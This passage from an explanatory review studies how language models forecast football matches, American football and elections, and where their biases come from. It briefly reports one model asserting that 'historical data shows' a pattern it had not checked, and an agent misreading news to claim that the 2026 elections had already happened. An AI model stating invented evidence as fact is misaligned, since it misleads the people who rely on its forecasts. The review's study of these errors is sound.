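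|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | 34 | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | 31 | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | 16 | +0.249 | +0.250 |

With only five topics, even a correlation this high narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Without the technology row, the correlation falls to 0.55, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 45% of the time.

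There were only 16 technology questions. If each event had an even chance of happening, luck alone would typically move the share that happened by about 12.5 percentage points. If fewer events happened than expected because of bad luck, the models and the crowd would look too optimistic by the same amount, because both forecast the same events.

For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation between the crowd's errors and the models' pattern was −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for the models' biases, or that the questions had changed. Shared luck could also explain the drop, because about three-quarters of the questions in the analysis came from the earlier period. The models' averages therefore mostly reflect the earlier outcomes, while the later crowd was forecasting different events. The drop could also be noise, as Spiro's test found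 no significant difference between the periods.

The models had probably memorized some of the answers. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27%, on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Removing them left the error correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. But this filter misses any result that only one or two models had memorized, and it removes good forecasts that didn't depend on memorization. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o scored 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, barely better than always answering 50%.

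*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example of a model recalling an outcome while appearing to forecast it. Given no financial information, the model put the chance that Amazon's capital spending would rise in the third quarter of 2020 at about 97%, and spending did rise. The model's tendency to give such answers rose sharply in years of heavy media coverage. News in the training text can therefore shape a forecast by supplying the result, even if the model learned no rule of thumb from it.

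Spiro's three models also belong to the 2024 generation, so his results may not describe current ones.

### Pretraining or later training

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from pretraining or from later training. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on Tulu-2 and Flan, two collections of instructions with example answers. They ran each combination three times with different random settings. Then they measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the paired questions from Malberg and colleagues' tests.

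Models had more similar biases when they shared the same pretraining than when they had learned from the same instructions, which is evidence against the instructions being the cause. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instructions and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

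This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than the choice of instructions. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped considerably. The two models also differ in architecture, so the study doesn't show that the biases come from their training text, let alone from the commentary in it.

The biases were also weak before instruction training. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability sways judgments of its logic, T5 scored −0.03 before training on Flan and 0.50 afterward. OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after training on Tulu-2. Most of the retrained models were biased in the same direction as their original, even when trained on the other model's instructions. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias and later training brings it out, but it could equally be that later training creates the bias and pretraining determines its direction.

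Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested one model, Olmo-3-7B, at four stages of training. They gave it 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted a bias if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They called the bias deep if the answer usually survived a change of setting, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't. Deep biases affected 9.8% of prompts after pretraining and 12.6% after the last stage, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If models learn sayings the same way, the sayings they apply regardless of how a question is worded probably come from pretraining.

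Vo and colleagues' conclusion that deep biases are harder to remove is only partly right. Retraining the model to vary its answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were more shallow ones to begin with, and both fell by about two-fifths. Only rewriting the prompt, the weaker remedy, had a clearly smaller effect on deep biases (a 15% reduction, compared with 23% for shallow ones).

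Some biases begin after pretraining. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat through pretraining and instruction training, then jumped when the developers trained the model on preferences between chat answers. A related model, trained on rankings of reasoning instead of chat answers, never developed the bias.

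Preference training can also damage calibration, which matters more for forecasting. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B on factual questions. The pretrained and instruction-trained versions were better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their assistant versions, which were 3.7% more accurate on average but had 13.1% more calibration error.

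Further training also made the Llama models' forecasts worse in the epidemic test by Merrill and colleagues. So a model might learn a frequency accurately in pretraining and still give poor probabilities after further training.

### Other reasons for models and people to agree

Human feedback could lead a model to favor narratives even if the pretraining text contained no such bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that when people with cognitive biases rate answers, a model trained on those ratings reproduces or even amplifies the biases. If raters prefer forecasts that tell a good story, the model would learn to produce such forecasts, and the bias should appear or grow during preference training.

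The training text may also include the forecasts themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasts from prediction websites can end up in training data or search results. A model that has memorized a mistaken 80% forecast from the Metaculus crowd will repeat the error without having learned the reasoning behind it. Models that search the web can also pick up a mistaken consensus from the pages they retrieve.

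Finally, people and models may make the same errors because both have learned accurate probabilities. Suppose two forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 90% chance. About ten of the events won't happen, and both forecasters will have large errors on the same ten, though neither is biased. When several models miss the same upset, as they did at the 2026 World Cup, they may all have judged the favorite's chances correctly.

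### Tracing a forecast to its source

No published study appears to have traced a specific forecast to commentary in a model's training data. Vo and colleagues came closest, though the answers they studied were not forecasts. When they asked Olmo-3-7B for a random number, the pretrained version always returned 1, but the instruction-trained version returned 42 in 73% of attempts. They searched the instruction data and found an example that gives 42 as a random number. Such matches were rare, however, and the researchers think that most biases come from patterns spread over many examples. A bias learned from a saying that thousands of columnists have repeated would probably come from many examples too.

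Changing the training text is a more promising approach. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about particular facts and found a consistent effect on whether models learned them, though some models learned a fact without the documents or failed to learn it with them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding text about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, a measure of bad behavior, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effects of such text but didn't remove them. So general discussion can change what a model does, at least when the discussion is about AI behavior.

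The same method would work for a saying used in forecasting, such as "2-0 is a dangerous lead." Researchers could invent a football league in which teams that lead 2-0 win 90% of the time, and train two copies of a model on its results. They would also train one copy on hundreds of columns that repeat the saying. If that copy gave the leading team a 75% chance and the other gave it 90%, the columns would have caused the difference. Because the league is invented, the model's earlier training could not have included its results or human forecasts about it. The researchers could then test both copies again after preference training to see whether the gap had closed.

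## Football: language models at the 2026 World Cup

No one seems to have built such a league, so the best evidence from football comes from real matches. At the men's World Cup in June and July 2026, 48 national teams played 104 matches, and several groups of researchers had language models forecast them before kickoff. The models couldn't have memorized the results of matches that hadn't been played, so these studies avoid a problem that weakened Spiro's. Bookmakers' odds for every match also provide a strong benchmark.

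Researchers turn odds into probabilities by removing the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a bookmaker pays out $2.10 for each dollar bet on a home win, $3.50 on a draw and $3.40 on an away win. Dividing 1 by each figure gives 47.6%, 28.6% and 29.4%. These add up to 105.6%, and the excess over 100% is the margin. Scaling them down to add up to 100% gives 45%, 27% and 28%. At a World Cup, "home" usually just means the team listed first.

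### Five studies of the same tournament

*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each match, every model received a file on both teams and the bookmaker's handicap line, which is the head start in goals that makes a bet on either side roughly even. The models could also search the web. Each model then chose one answer to each of seven questions, including the outcome, the exact score and whether both teams would score. Together with questions about the groups and the whole tournament, this produced 4,494 scored predictions.

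Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, instead asked four chatbots for the probability of each of the three outcomes. The chatbots searched the web before answering and staked up to $100 of imaginary money. Afterward they received the score and wrote about what they had missed.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) also collected probabilities. Seven models each forecast every match 12 times, once for each combination of two prompts, three forecast times, and web search on or off, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

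*WorldCupArena* (2026), by Wang, Gui and colleagues, is a separate study from the similarly named *WORLDCUP ARENA*. It covers 13 systems. Nine received a prepared package of news, statistics and odds, and the other four searched for their own evidence. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten assistants forecast the whole tournament once, before it began.

| Study | Systems | Correct outcomes | Market or bookmaker's favorite |
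|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6, with web search | 61.5–66.3% | 64.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | 4, with web search | 65.4–68.3% | 68.3% |
| Schröder and colleagues | 7, with web search, two hours before kickoff | 60.1–65.9% | 63.5% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13, some with web search | 58.6–70.7% | 65.4% (Polymarket), 68.3% (BetVictor) |
| Shianifar and Faiud | 10, before the tournament, group matches only | 58.3–63.9% | not collected |

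Figures can safely be compared only within a row, because the studies took their odds from different sources at different times. Their draw counts also differ. Wang, Bian and colleagues counted 27 matches that were level after 90 minutes, while the rate that Schröder and colleagues report implies 29.

### Level with the bookmakers

The six models in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study correctly predicted 63.9% of match outcomes on average. Always picking the bookmaker's favorite would have been right 64.4% of the time, and the models themselves picked the favorite in 86% to 90% of matches. Only Claude beat that strategy, by two matches, or 1.9 percentage points. Luck typically moves accuracy over 104 matches by nearly five points, so this lead is little evidence that Claude predicts better.

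The Brier scores show the same pattern. With three possible outcomes, the score is the sum of the squared errors for all three. It runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always gives each outcome a one-third chance scores 0.667. The four agents that Ding and colleagues tested scored between 0.471 and 0.483, while the market scored 0.469. In Schröder and colleagues' study, Gemini scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. The other six models did slightly worse than the odds.

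A broad base rate helps very little here. In Wang, Bian and colleagues' count, the most common outcome happened in 47 matches, a draw in 27 and the third outcome in 30. A forecaster who knew these frequencies in advance and gave them for every match would have scored about 0.645, barely better than giving each outcome a one-third chance. Evidence about the case improved the score only slightly in the earlier warning-sign example, but it accounts for most of the improvement in football, because a match such as Spain against Cape Verde has little in common with an average one. A more useful reference class is matches between teams of similarly unequal strength, and the odds summarize those results fairly well. Ding and colleagues found that heavy favorites, given about an 81% chance by the odds, won roughly that often.

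Wang, Bian and colleagues also argue that more information didn't help. Their models were right 86.5% of the time in the round of 32 but 8.3% of the time (one pick out of 12) in the semi-finals, when the models had the most information about the teams. But there were only two semi-finals, and the bookmaker's favorites lost both.

Schröder and colleagues tested whether web search helped by turning it on and off for the same matches. With search, the average Brier score a day before kickoff improved from 0.535 to 0.512, a small gain that was probably not due to chance. Wang, Gui and colleagues found no gain when they compared three models with and without search, but the versions with search lacked the prepared evidence that the others had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

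### Why a good forecaster rarely picks a draw

Wang, Bian and colleagues' models each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, when 27 occurred, and the researchers call this conservative. Twelve Chinese models also predicted too few draws in a public contest against football fans. Phoenix Tech's *12大AI集体预测世界杯* (2026) reports that about three of their 108 picks on nine early draws were right. Liu's *12个国产AI猜了100场球* (2026) reports that after 100 matches, the models had been right 65.7% of the time and the fans 58.9%. All twelve models were wrong about the same 15 matches, 11 of which were draws.

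Predicting few or no draws doesn't necessarily mean the models ignored the base rate, which is about a quarter of matches. Suppose the probabilities for the match priced above are exactly right, at 45% for a home win, 27% for a draw and 28% for an away win. A forecaster who can give only one answer should say "home win". Over 100 such matches, this forecaster would be right 45 times on average without ever predicting a draw, even though an average of 27 would end in one. Picking a draw in 27 of the matches, to match the frequency, would lower the expected number of correct picks to about 40. That would be the same mistake as the probability matching in Zaroukian's coin test.

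The most likely of three outcomes must have a probability of at least a third, and draws rarely reach that. So the models may have picked too many draws. Each model picked against the bookmaker's favorite in only 10 to 15 matches. A draw pick always goes against the favorite, so draws must make up more than half of each model's picks against the favorite.

Picking too few draws would suggest that the models neglect them only if their stated draw probabilities were also too low. Wang, Bian and colleagues collected no probabilities, but two of the other studies did. In Ding and colleagues' study, the agents' average draw probabilities ranged from 22.7% to 23.8%, and the market's was 22.9%. Wang, Bian and colleagues counted draws in 26% of matches, two or three points above the agents' averages. That gap is unremarkable, because if the true rate were 23%, the share of draws in 104 matches would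 typically vary by about four points by chance.

Schröder and colleagues' models gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, while 27.9% of matches were drawn. That gap isn't statistically significant either, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high. Distinguishing a real three-point shortfall from chance would take about 700 matches, or seven World Cups of this size. Averages also can't show whether the models raised the draw probability for evenly matched teams. But there is no sign that the models neglected draws more than the bookmakers did.

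Schröder and colleagues also found that models can predict draws more often without giving draws a higher probability. One prompt asked for the most likely score and then probabilities, and the other reversed the order. When the models gave probabilities first, they predicted a drawn score about four percentage points more often, but their average draw probability fell by 0.2 points. This can happen because a home win is spread over many scores (1-0, 2-0, 2-1 and so on), while most draws are 0-0 or 1-1. The most likely single score can therefore be 1-1 even when the home team is more likely to win than draw.

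A similar problem affects the predicted scores that Wang, Bian and colleagues collected, 28% of which were 2-1. They describe this as crowding onto a single typical result, a habit the models might have learned from match reports. But the researchers also required each model's seven answers to be consistent, and 2-1 is the lowest score in which the favorite wins, both teams score and there are at least three goals. A forecaster who thinks each of these is slightly more likely than not will end up at 2-1, even if 1-0 is more likely. On average, the models got 13.5% of scores right, the same as the share of matches that ended in the tournament's most common score.

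### Upsets that every model missed

Spain was an 89% favorite against Cape Verde. All 13 systems in Wang, Gui and colleagues' study predicted that Spain would win 3-0 or 4-0, but the match ended 0-0. Every system also missed the 2-2 draw between the Netherlands and Japan and England's 6-4 win over France in the third-place match. The researchers conclude that models can all be wrong about the same favorite. These misses may not reflect a shared bias, though, because a team with a true 89% chance of winning still fails to win about one match in nine.

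Ding and colleagues describe eight matches that all four agents got wrong, including Norway's win over Brazil and Belgium's 4-1 win over the United States. This count appears to cover only the 32 knockout matches, since the agents made the same pick in 92% of matches and were right about two-thirds of the time, so all four must have been wrong about roughly 30 matches over the whole tournament.

When the agents reflected on wrong picks, the factor they most often said they had missed was the underdog's defensive organization (62% of reflections). They most often said they had overrated the quality of the favorite's squad (40%). Ding and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems give less weight to a favorite's talent when the favorite faces a disciplined defense.

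This advice would probably have made the forecasts worse, because the agents already underestimated favorites. Their top picks won, on average, 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the stated probabilities implied. The market also underestimated favorites. Those priced near 48% won 62% of the time, and those priced near 62% won 78%. An analysis of failures alone will nearly always find that the favorite was overrated. A fair test would also count the matches in which a favorite beat a disciplined defense.

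The agents also knew the score when they wrote their reflections. Before Brazil played Norway, one agent gave Brazil a 55% chance and mentioned Norway's "historical edge" as a reason why an upset was possible. After Norway won 2-1, the agent listed "Norway's historical dominance" among the things it had missed. But it had already mentioned the record before the match and given it limited weight, which was reasonable because a few old matches between different players are weak evidence about the next one.

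A saying such as "there are no easy games at a World Cup" could make a forecaster underrate favorites in this way. But the market also underrated them, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would appear to underrate them in a tournament with fewer upsets than usual.

### Brazil, England and reputation

Brazil has won more World Cups than any other country, and models often expected it to do well in 2026. All 13 systems in Wang, Gui and colleagues' study named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as semi-finalists, but England got there instead of Brazil. Of the ten assistants in Shianifar and Faiud's study, four picked Brazil as champion, three picked France, two picked Argentina and one picked Spain, which won. Liu reports that five of the twelve Chinese models picked Brazil and none picked England.

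These picks are weak evidence that reputation swayed the models. The bracket put the winners of Brazil's and England's groups in the same quarter, so a forecaster who expected both teams to win their groups could pick only one of them for the semi-finals. The 13 systems may have shared just one mistake, which was expecting Brazil to get through that quarter.

The same models gave different answers in other studies. In Wang, Bian and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 received a summary of all 48 teams, and both correctly named all four semi-finalists. Three of the six models in that study correctly picked Spain as champion. In Schröder and colleagues' study, France was the most common choice, with 18 of 28 forecasts. If the models strongly favored Brazil, one would expect them to keep picking it when the prompt changed.

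Picking a champion raises the same difficulty as picking a draw. If the strongest team has a 20% chance of winning the tournament, a good forecaster will pick it and be wrong four times out of five. To show that reputation misled a model, researchers would need to compare the model's stated probability for a famous team with the betting market's on the same day. Shianifar and Faiud collected neither full probabilities nor odds.

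Individual matches don't settle the question either. Liu reports that the Chinese models made 36 picks on the matches in which Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil were eliminated, all of them wrong. He attributes this to the historical strength of the traditional powers. But a team can be both famous and strong, and Ding and colleagues describe Germany as a heavy favorite in its match. An error the market also made can't be evidence that reputation affects models in particular.

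### Did the stated reasons change the forecast?

Ding and colleagues used keywords to count how often the agents mentioned each of 13 factors. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92% of them, but Gemini did so in only 12%, writing mostly about attack, defense and form. Grok often cited squad depth (88%), form (76%) and FIFA's rankings (61%). Claude mentioned the unpredictability of knockout football in 53% of its forecasts. Form is the closest of these factors to "momentum", and a commentator who praises a team's experience might also mention its squad depth.

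These different explanations came with nearly identical forecasts. ChatGPT and Grok made the same pick in all 104 matches. Every agent's probabilities for the first-listed team, including Gemini's, correlated with the market's at 0.97 or higher. If form or experience had pulled any agent far from the odds, the correlation would have been lower. Much of the talk about form therefore seems to have had little effect on the forecasts. It could also reflect how the agents actually made them, because form and squad quality influence the odds too, and an agent that weighed them sensibly would end up close to the market.

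It is less clear that the agents simply copied the odds. With web search off, Schröder and colleagues' models couldn't look up odds, yet their forecasts were only slightly worse and agreed with one another about as closely as with search on. The models had presumably learned in training roughly how strong each team was, which is much of what the odds measure. Ding and colleagues suggest that models share errors because they read the same web pages, but the close agreement without search suggests that the pages are not the main reason.

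Schröder and colleagues also checked 1,456 explanations for "generic unsupported claims", a category that includes football clichés with no facts behind them. These claims were 18 percentage points more common without web search. With search, the models mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often and the odds 60 points more often. Models with fewer facts seem to have used clichés instead. The forecasts changed little, which again suggests that the clichés were added to the explanations rather than used to make the forecasts.

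But the cliché count is unreliable. Another language model did most of the labeling, and its cliché labels agreed with a human reader's only slightly more often than expected by chance. Web search also changed both the information the models had and what they wrote, so the comparison can't show whether a cliché affected any forecast. Schröder and colleagues warn that the explanations don't show which information influenced the probabilities.

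The agents' bets differed much more than their forecasts did. Claude cited the market every time, but 58% of its bets were on draws or underdogs rather than the market's favorite, a higher share than for any other agent. Those bets lost 24% of the money staked on them, and Claude finished 18% down overall. Grok bet against the favorite only 5% of the time and finished 10% up, about the same return as betting on the favorite in every match. Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market lost money for all four agents, but by their figures Grok made a 33% profit on its five such bets.

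Claude's bets show that a small disagreement with the odds can change a decision even when it barely changes the forecast. An agent that gives an underdog a 22% chance when the odds imply 20% nearly agrees with the market, but may bet on the underdog because the odds look favorable. So a story about an outsider could affect a model's bets even if it only slightly changes the model's probabilities. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether stories caused Claude's disagreements with the odds.

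None of the five studies added a sentence such as "Norway has the momentum" to half of the prompts to see whether the probabilities moved, which would settle the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues did collect data that could show whether models follow the saying that 2-0 is a dangerous lead and underrate teams that are ahead by that score. They had three models update their forecasts about every seven minutes during matches, using the current score and statistics. Accuracy rose from 55–67% just before a change in the score to 77–79% just after it.

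### Experts, amateurs and a bot in American football

Commentators who talk about momentum don't necessarily use it to make their picks. Montgomery and Lee (2021), in *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*, studied picks for the 256 regular-season National Football League (NFL) games of 2017. They compared 71 media experts with 1,700 people recruited online and asked whether either group followed certain simple rules.

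| Rule | Games it applied to | Times it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the home team | 256 | 140 (55%) |
| Pick the team with the better record | 187 | 116 (62%) |
| Pick the media's consensus choice | 256 | 172 (67%) |
| Pick the team that won by surprise last time | 64 | 32 (50%) |

The last rule, a version of momentum, did no better than a coin toss. Montgomery and Lee found no support for a similar rule about surprise losses either.

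Picking the home team is weak evidence that a forecaster favors home teams when everyone expects that team to win. Montgomery and Lee therefore used a statistical model that accounted for how hard each game was to predict. The experts favored home teams, teams with better records and the consensus by close to the amount that would have maximized their correct picks. The amateurs favored all three too little. Neither group favored teams coming off a surprise win. On average, the experts got about 160 games right and the amateurs about 146.

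The consensus result is partly circular, because the consensus came from the same website as the experts' picks and presumably included many of them. The results for home teams and records, which don't have this problem, suggest that experts can follow rules of thumb and forecast well, as long as the rules are true. The study covers only one season, but it also suggests that pundits' picks may be a better source for a language model to learn from than their commentary. Nothing in these experts' picks would lead a model to favor a team after a surprise win, but talk about momentum might.

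There is much less evidence on how language models forecast the NFL. Logic's *Three Years Of Predicting Football with LLMs* is one practitioner's record of a bot that picks winners from team statistics and news on the sports site ESPN. The author didn't tell the bot which team was the favorite or how the public had voted, which made it harder for the bot to copy those picks, though the news articles may have mentioned them. In the latest season, the bot picked 64% of winners and finished in the top 5.9% of about 250,000 entrants in ESPN's contest.

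The bot also picked against the point spread, a handicap meant to make each game close to even, and was right 53.3% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well in about 15% of 272-game regular seasons, though the author calls the bot's result statistically significant. The bot ranked in the top 1.5% of entrants on this measure. If every entrant had tossed a coin for every game, around 15% of them would have matched the bot, so many must have skipped games or done worse than chance. The rank is therefore weak evidence of skill, although the author doubts that other entrants' missed picks can fully explain it.

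The author suspects that the bot favors teams with a history of winning, such as the New England Patriots. The bot picked them to win the Super Bowl in February 2026, and they lost, but one game can't confirm the suspicion. For next season, the author is considering replacing the team names in the statistics and news with "Team A" and "Team B". If the bot forecast each game with and without the names, any consistent difference between the two probabilities would measure how much it relies on what it already associates with a team.

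## Elections: precedents, polls and turnout

There have been only 60 American presidential elections, whereas a football forecaster has thousands of past matches to draw on. Commentators discuss each election for a year or more, so they easily turn chance patterns into precedents. Language models learn these precedents from their training text, along with the polls and results they could use instead.

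### A good precedent and a bad one

During the 2012 campaign, commentators often noted that no president since Franklin Roosevelt had won re-election with unemployment above 7.2%. Only three had tried (Gerald Ford, Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush), and all lost. The threshold was 7.2% because Ronald Reagan won at that rate in 1984, and the count started after Roosevelt because he had won with much higher unemployment. High unemployment probably does hurt a president's chances, but the rule had a perfect record only because its cutoffs excluded these two wins. Barack Obama broke it by winning in 2012 with unemployment just under 8%.

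A better precedent comes from midterm elections, which fall two years into a president's term. The president's party lost seats in the House of Representatives in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, all except 1998 and 2002.

That record alone doesn't rule out chance. A pundit who tried 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts would have about a one-in-three chance of finding one that matched the outcome at least 18 times out of 20, or failed to match it at least 18 times. But the midterm pattern also has plausible causes. For example, a president's supporters are less likely to vote when the president is not on the ballot. The pattern has held in all six midterms since 2002, including November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Miller reported in *Balance of power latest* (2026). The exceptions, Bill Clinton in 1998 and George W. Bush in 2002, both had approval ratings above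 60%, so forecasters know to check the president's approval rating.

A pattern supported by evidence can still mislead forecasters. Presidential candidates often rise in the polls after their party's convention and then fall back, so Nate Silver's 2024 forecasting model subtracted one to two points from Kamala Harris's polling averages in the weeks after hers. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), her polls didn't rise, so the adjustment shifted the model's forecast toward Donald Trump. No market or competing model moved the same way. Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the candidate only a month before the convention, so she may already have had her rise in the polls. Silver's model was a conventional statistical one, so language models are not alone in applying a base rate to a case it doesn't fit.

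### A 24-year ceiling in New York

A language model made a similar mistake about the New York mayoral election of November 2025. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes a *forecasting agent*, a language model that searches and reads sources before it gives a probability. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered a question from the BTF-2 benchmark about whether voters would cast at least 1.3 million ballots. It gave this a 25% chance because no mayoral general election had reached that number since 2001, but about 2.2 million people voted.

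None of the five mayoral elections between 2001 and 2025 reached the threshold. From that count, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/7, or 14%. Moving from 14% to 25% doubles the odds, from 1:6 to 1:3. So if the agent started from this count, it treated everything else it knew about the race as evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.

FutureSearch says several features of the case deserved more weight. The turnout ceiling came from years of uncompetitive races. The city's closed primaries, in which only party members can vote, had shut out about 1.4 million voters, and an independent candidate was now seeking their votes. The 2025 primary had already drawn about as many voters as recent general elections.

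The primary turnout was especially strong evidence that the city would reach the threshold in November. Recent general elections had drawn between 1.1 and 1.2 million voters. If the primary voters came back, the city needed at most another 200,000, or one in seven of the people who couldn't vote in the primary.

The choice of reference class also made a large difference. The four mayoral elections from 1989 to 2001 all passed 1.3 million votes. Starting the count in 1989 gives four out of nine, which becomes 45% under the same rule. Doubling those odds gives about 63%, so the agent could have made the same small adjustment for the facts of the case and still predicted high turnout. Starting in 1989 isn't obviously right either. A class of only competitive races would be better, although there have been few of them.

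The agent's main mistake was therefore choosing a bad reference class, and it made this worse by giving too little weight to the features of the case. The ceiling was a frequency, and nothing in FutureSearch's account suggests that the agent had picked it up from commentators. But it resembles a bad precedent, because "not since 2001" starts the count just after the last counterexample, as "not since Roosevelt" did.

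Bad luck is not a good explanation for the failed forecast, even though events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time and FutureSearch chose this case because the forecast failed. Turnout was about 70% above the threshold, and an agent that thought 1.3 million unlikely presumably thought 2.2 million close to impossible. It is harder to say how much the ceiling contributed, because the evidence is the agent's own explanation. Running the agent again without the turnout history would help to show this.

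### A trading agent and its historical claims

*Can AI Reason About Politics?*, from the newsletter Free Systems, describes an agent that the newsletter's writer, a political scientist, built to bet on politics. The agent downloads political contracts from Kalshi, a prediction market, and uses Claude Haiku to read the rules for each one. It then searches a large news database, and two stronger models, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.5, interpret the articles, compare them with the market price and estimate a probability.

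The agent's favorite bet was on Republicans to win both the House and the Senate in 2026. It put the chance at 52.9%, compared with the market's 20%. Republicans had won 220 of the 435 House seats in 2024, so a net loss of three would end their majority. The president's party had lost at least four seats in 18 of the previous 20 midterms, which suggests a chance of about 10% for keeping the House, before considering the Senate. Traders may have given a higher figure because Texas and other states had redrawn their districts to help Republicans.

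The agent explained its prediction by saying that the elections had already taken place and Republicans had won. It had presumably confused 2026 with 2024. So this error came from misreading the news, and applying the old saying about midterms would have corrected it.

The agent also gave Britain's Labour Party a 4.1% chance of winning the next general election, when the market gave it about 25%. The author thinks the agent relied too much on current polls and did not account for Britain's voting system, which has historically favored the two largest parties. That historical pattern is also a general rule, and the author concedes that British politics has produced surprises. A simpler reason for caution is that the election may not happen until 2029, and polls taken years ahead are weak evidence.

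In another case, Sonnet invented a frequency. Asked whether the Ronettes' "Sleigh Ride" would reach the top ten of the American singles chart at Christmas, it answered that "historical data shows" the song rarely if ever does, but it had done so in several recent years. When three other models pointed this out, Sonnet admitted that it hadn't checked.

The models used similar generalizations in a successful bet on whether the Trump administration would release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by 28 December 2025. Sonnet wrote that voluntary releases that cause political trouble are rare, and GPT-5.2 referred to its "base-rate view", but neither gave a count. After discussing it, they put the chance at 18% and 12%, while the market price implied about 50%. The administration released nothing, and the author made a 60% profit, but one win doesn't show that the generalizations were accurate.

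This design can't separate the influence of sayings on the forecasts from that of other information, because the models were given the news and the market price together. The models' large disagreements with the market show only that they weren't simply copying its price.

Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* describes a later test on the state's Senate primaries in March 2026. Traders on Kalshi put Ken Paxton's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 82%, while he led John Cornyn by only 2.3 points in a polling average. The polls were a better guide to the first round, in which Cornyn finished about 1.2 points ahead but neither won a majority. Paxton, the market's favorite, later became the nominee.

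Agents trading without human help that night were too slow to be useful, and they suggested bets based on long chains of events, such as a Paxton win emboldening Trump's supporters and so prolonging a government shutdown. Each extra step makes such a story more vivid but less likely, as in the Linda problem. The newsletter gives no probabilities for these chains, so they can't be scored against the polls or the market.

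Tests on larger sets of political questions measure models' accuracy but don't show why they scored as they did. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training. On up to 64 political questions, Brier scores ranged from 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.220 for a small version of Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the New York forecast, scored 0.219. All six models did better than a forecaster who always said 50%, which would score 0.25. But if only 20% of the events happened, a forecaster who always said 20% would score 0.16 and beat every model.

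*Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that models generally won fewer than half of their bets on political markets. A model can forecast well and still lose most of its bets, because a fairly priced 20-cent contract should lose four times out of five.

### Asking models how people will vote

Some researchers ask models to estimate poll results instead of naming a winner. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses model answers that Cen and other researchers collected almost daily during the 2024 campaign. The prompt asked what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they viewed Harris or Trump favorably. The paper compares the answers from nine model configurations with five ordinary polls.

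All nine models overestimated Harris's favorability. Their median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo estimated it at above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. Models with web access were not consistently closer to the polls.

Outdated polls are an unlikely explanation, because Harris was less popular before she became the candidate, so repeating old figures would have made the estimates too low. The models may have learned from favorable coverage of her or picked up a bias in later training. The study can't distinguish these explanations, or separate repeated opinion from polling data, because it didn't vary what the models read about Harris. Estimating favorability is also different from forecasting who will win, and the models are too old to show what current ones would do.

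Other studies give a model thousands of voter profiles, ask how each person would vote, and add up the answers. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports two such simulations of the 2024 presidential election, which correctly predicted the winner in 46 and 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). Copying the 2020 map would have got 45 right, because only six states changed sides. Both simulations overestimated Harris's vote.

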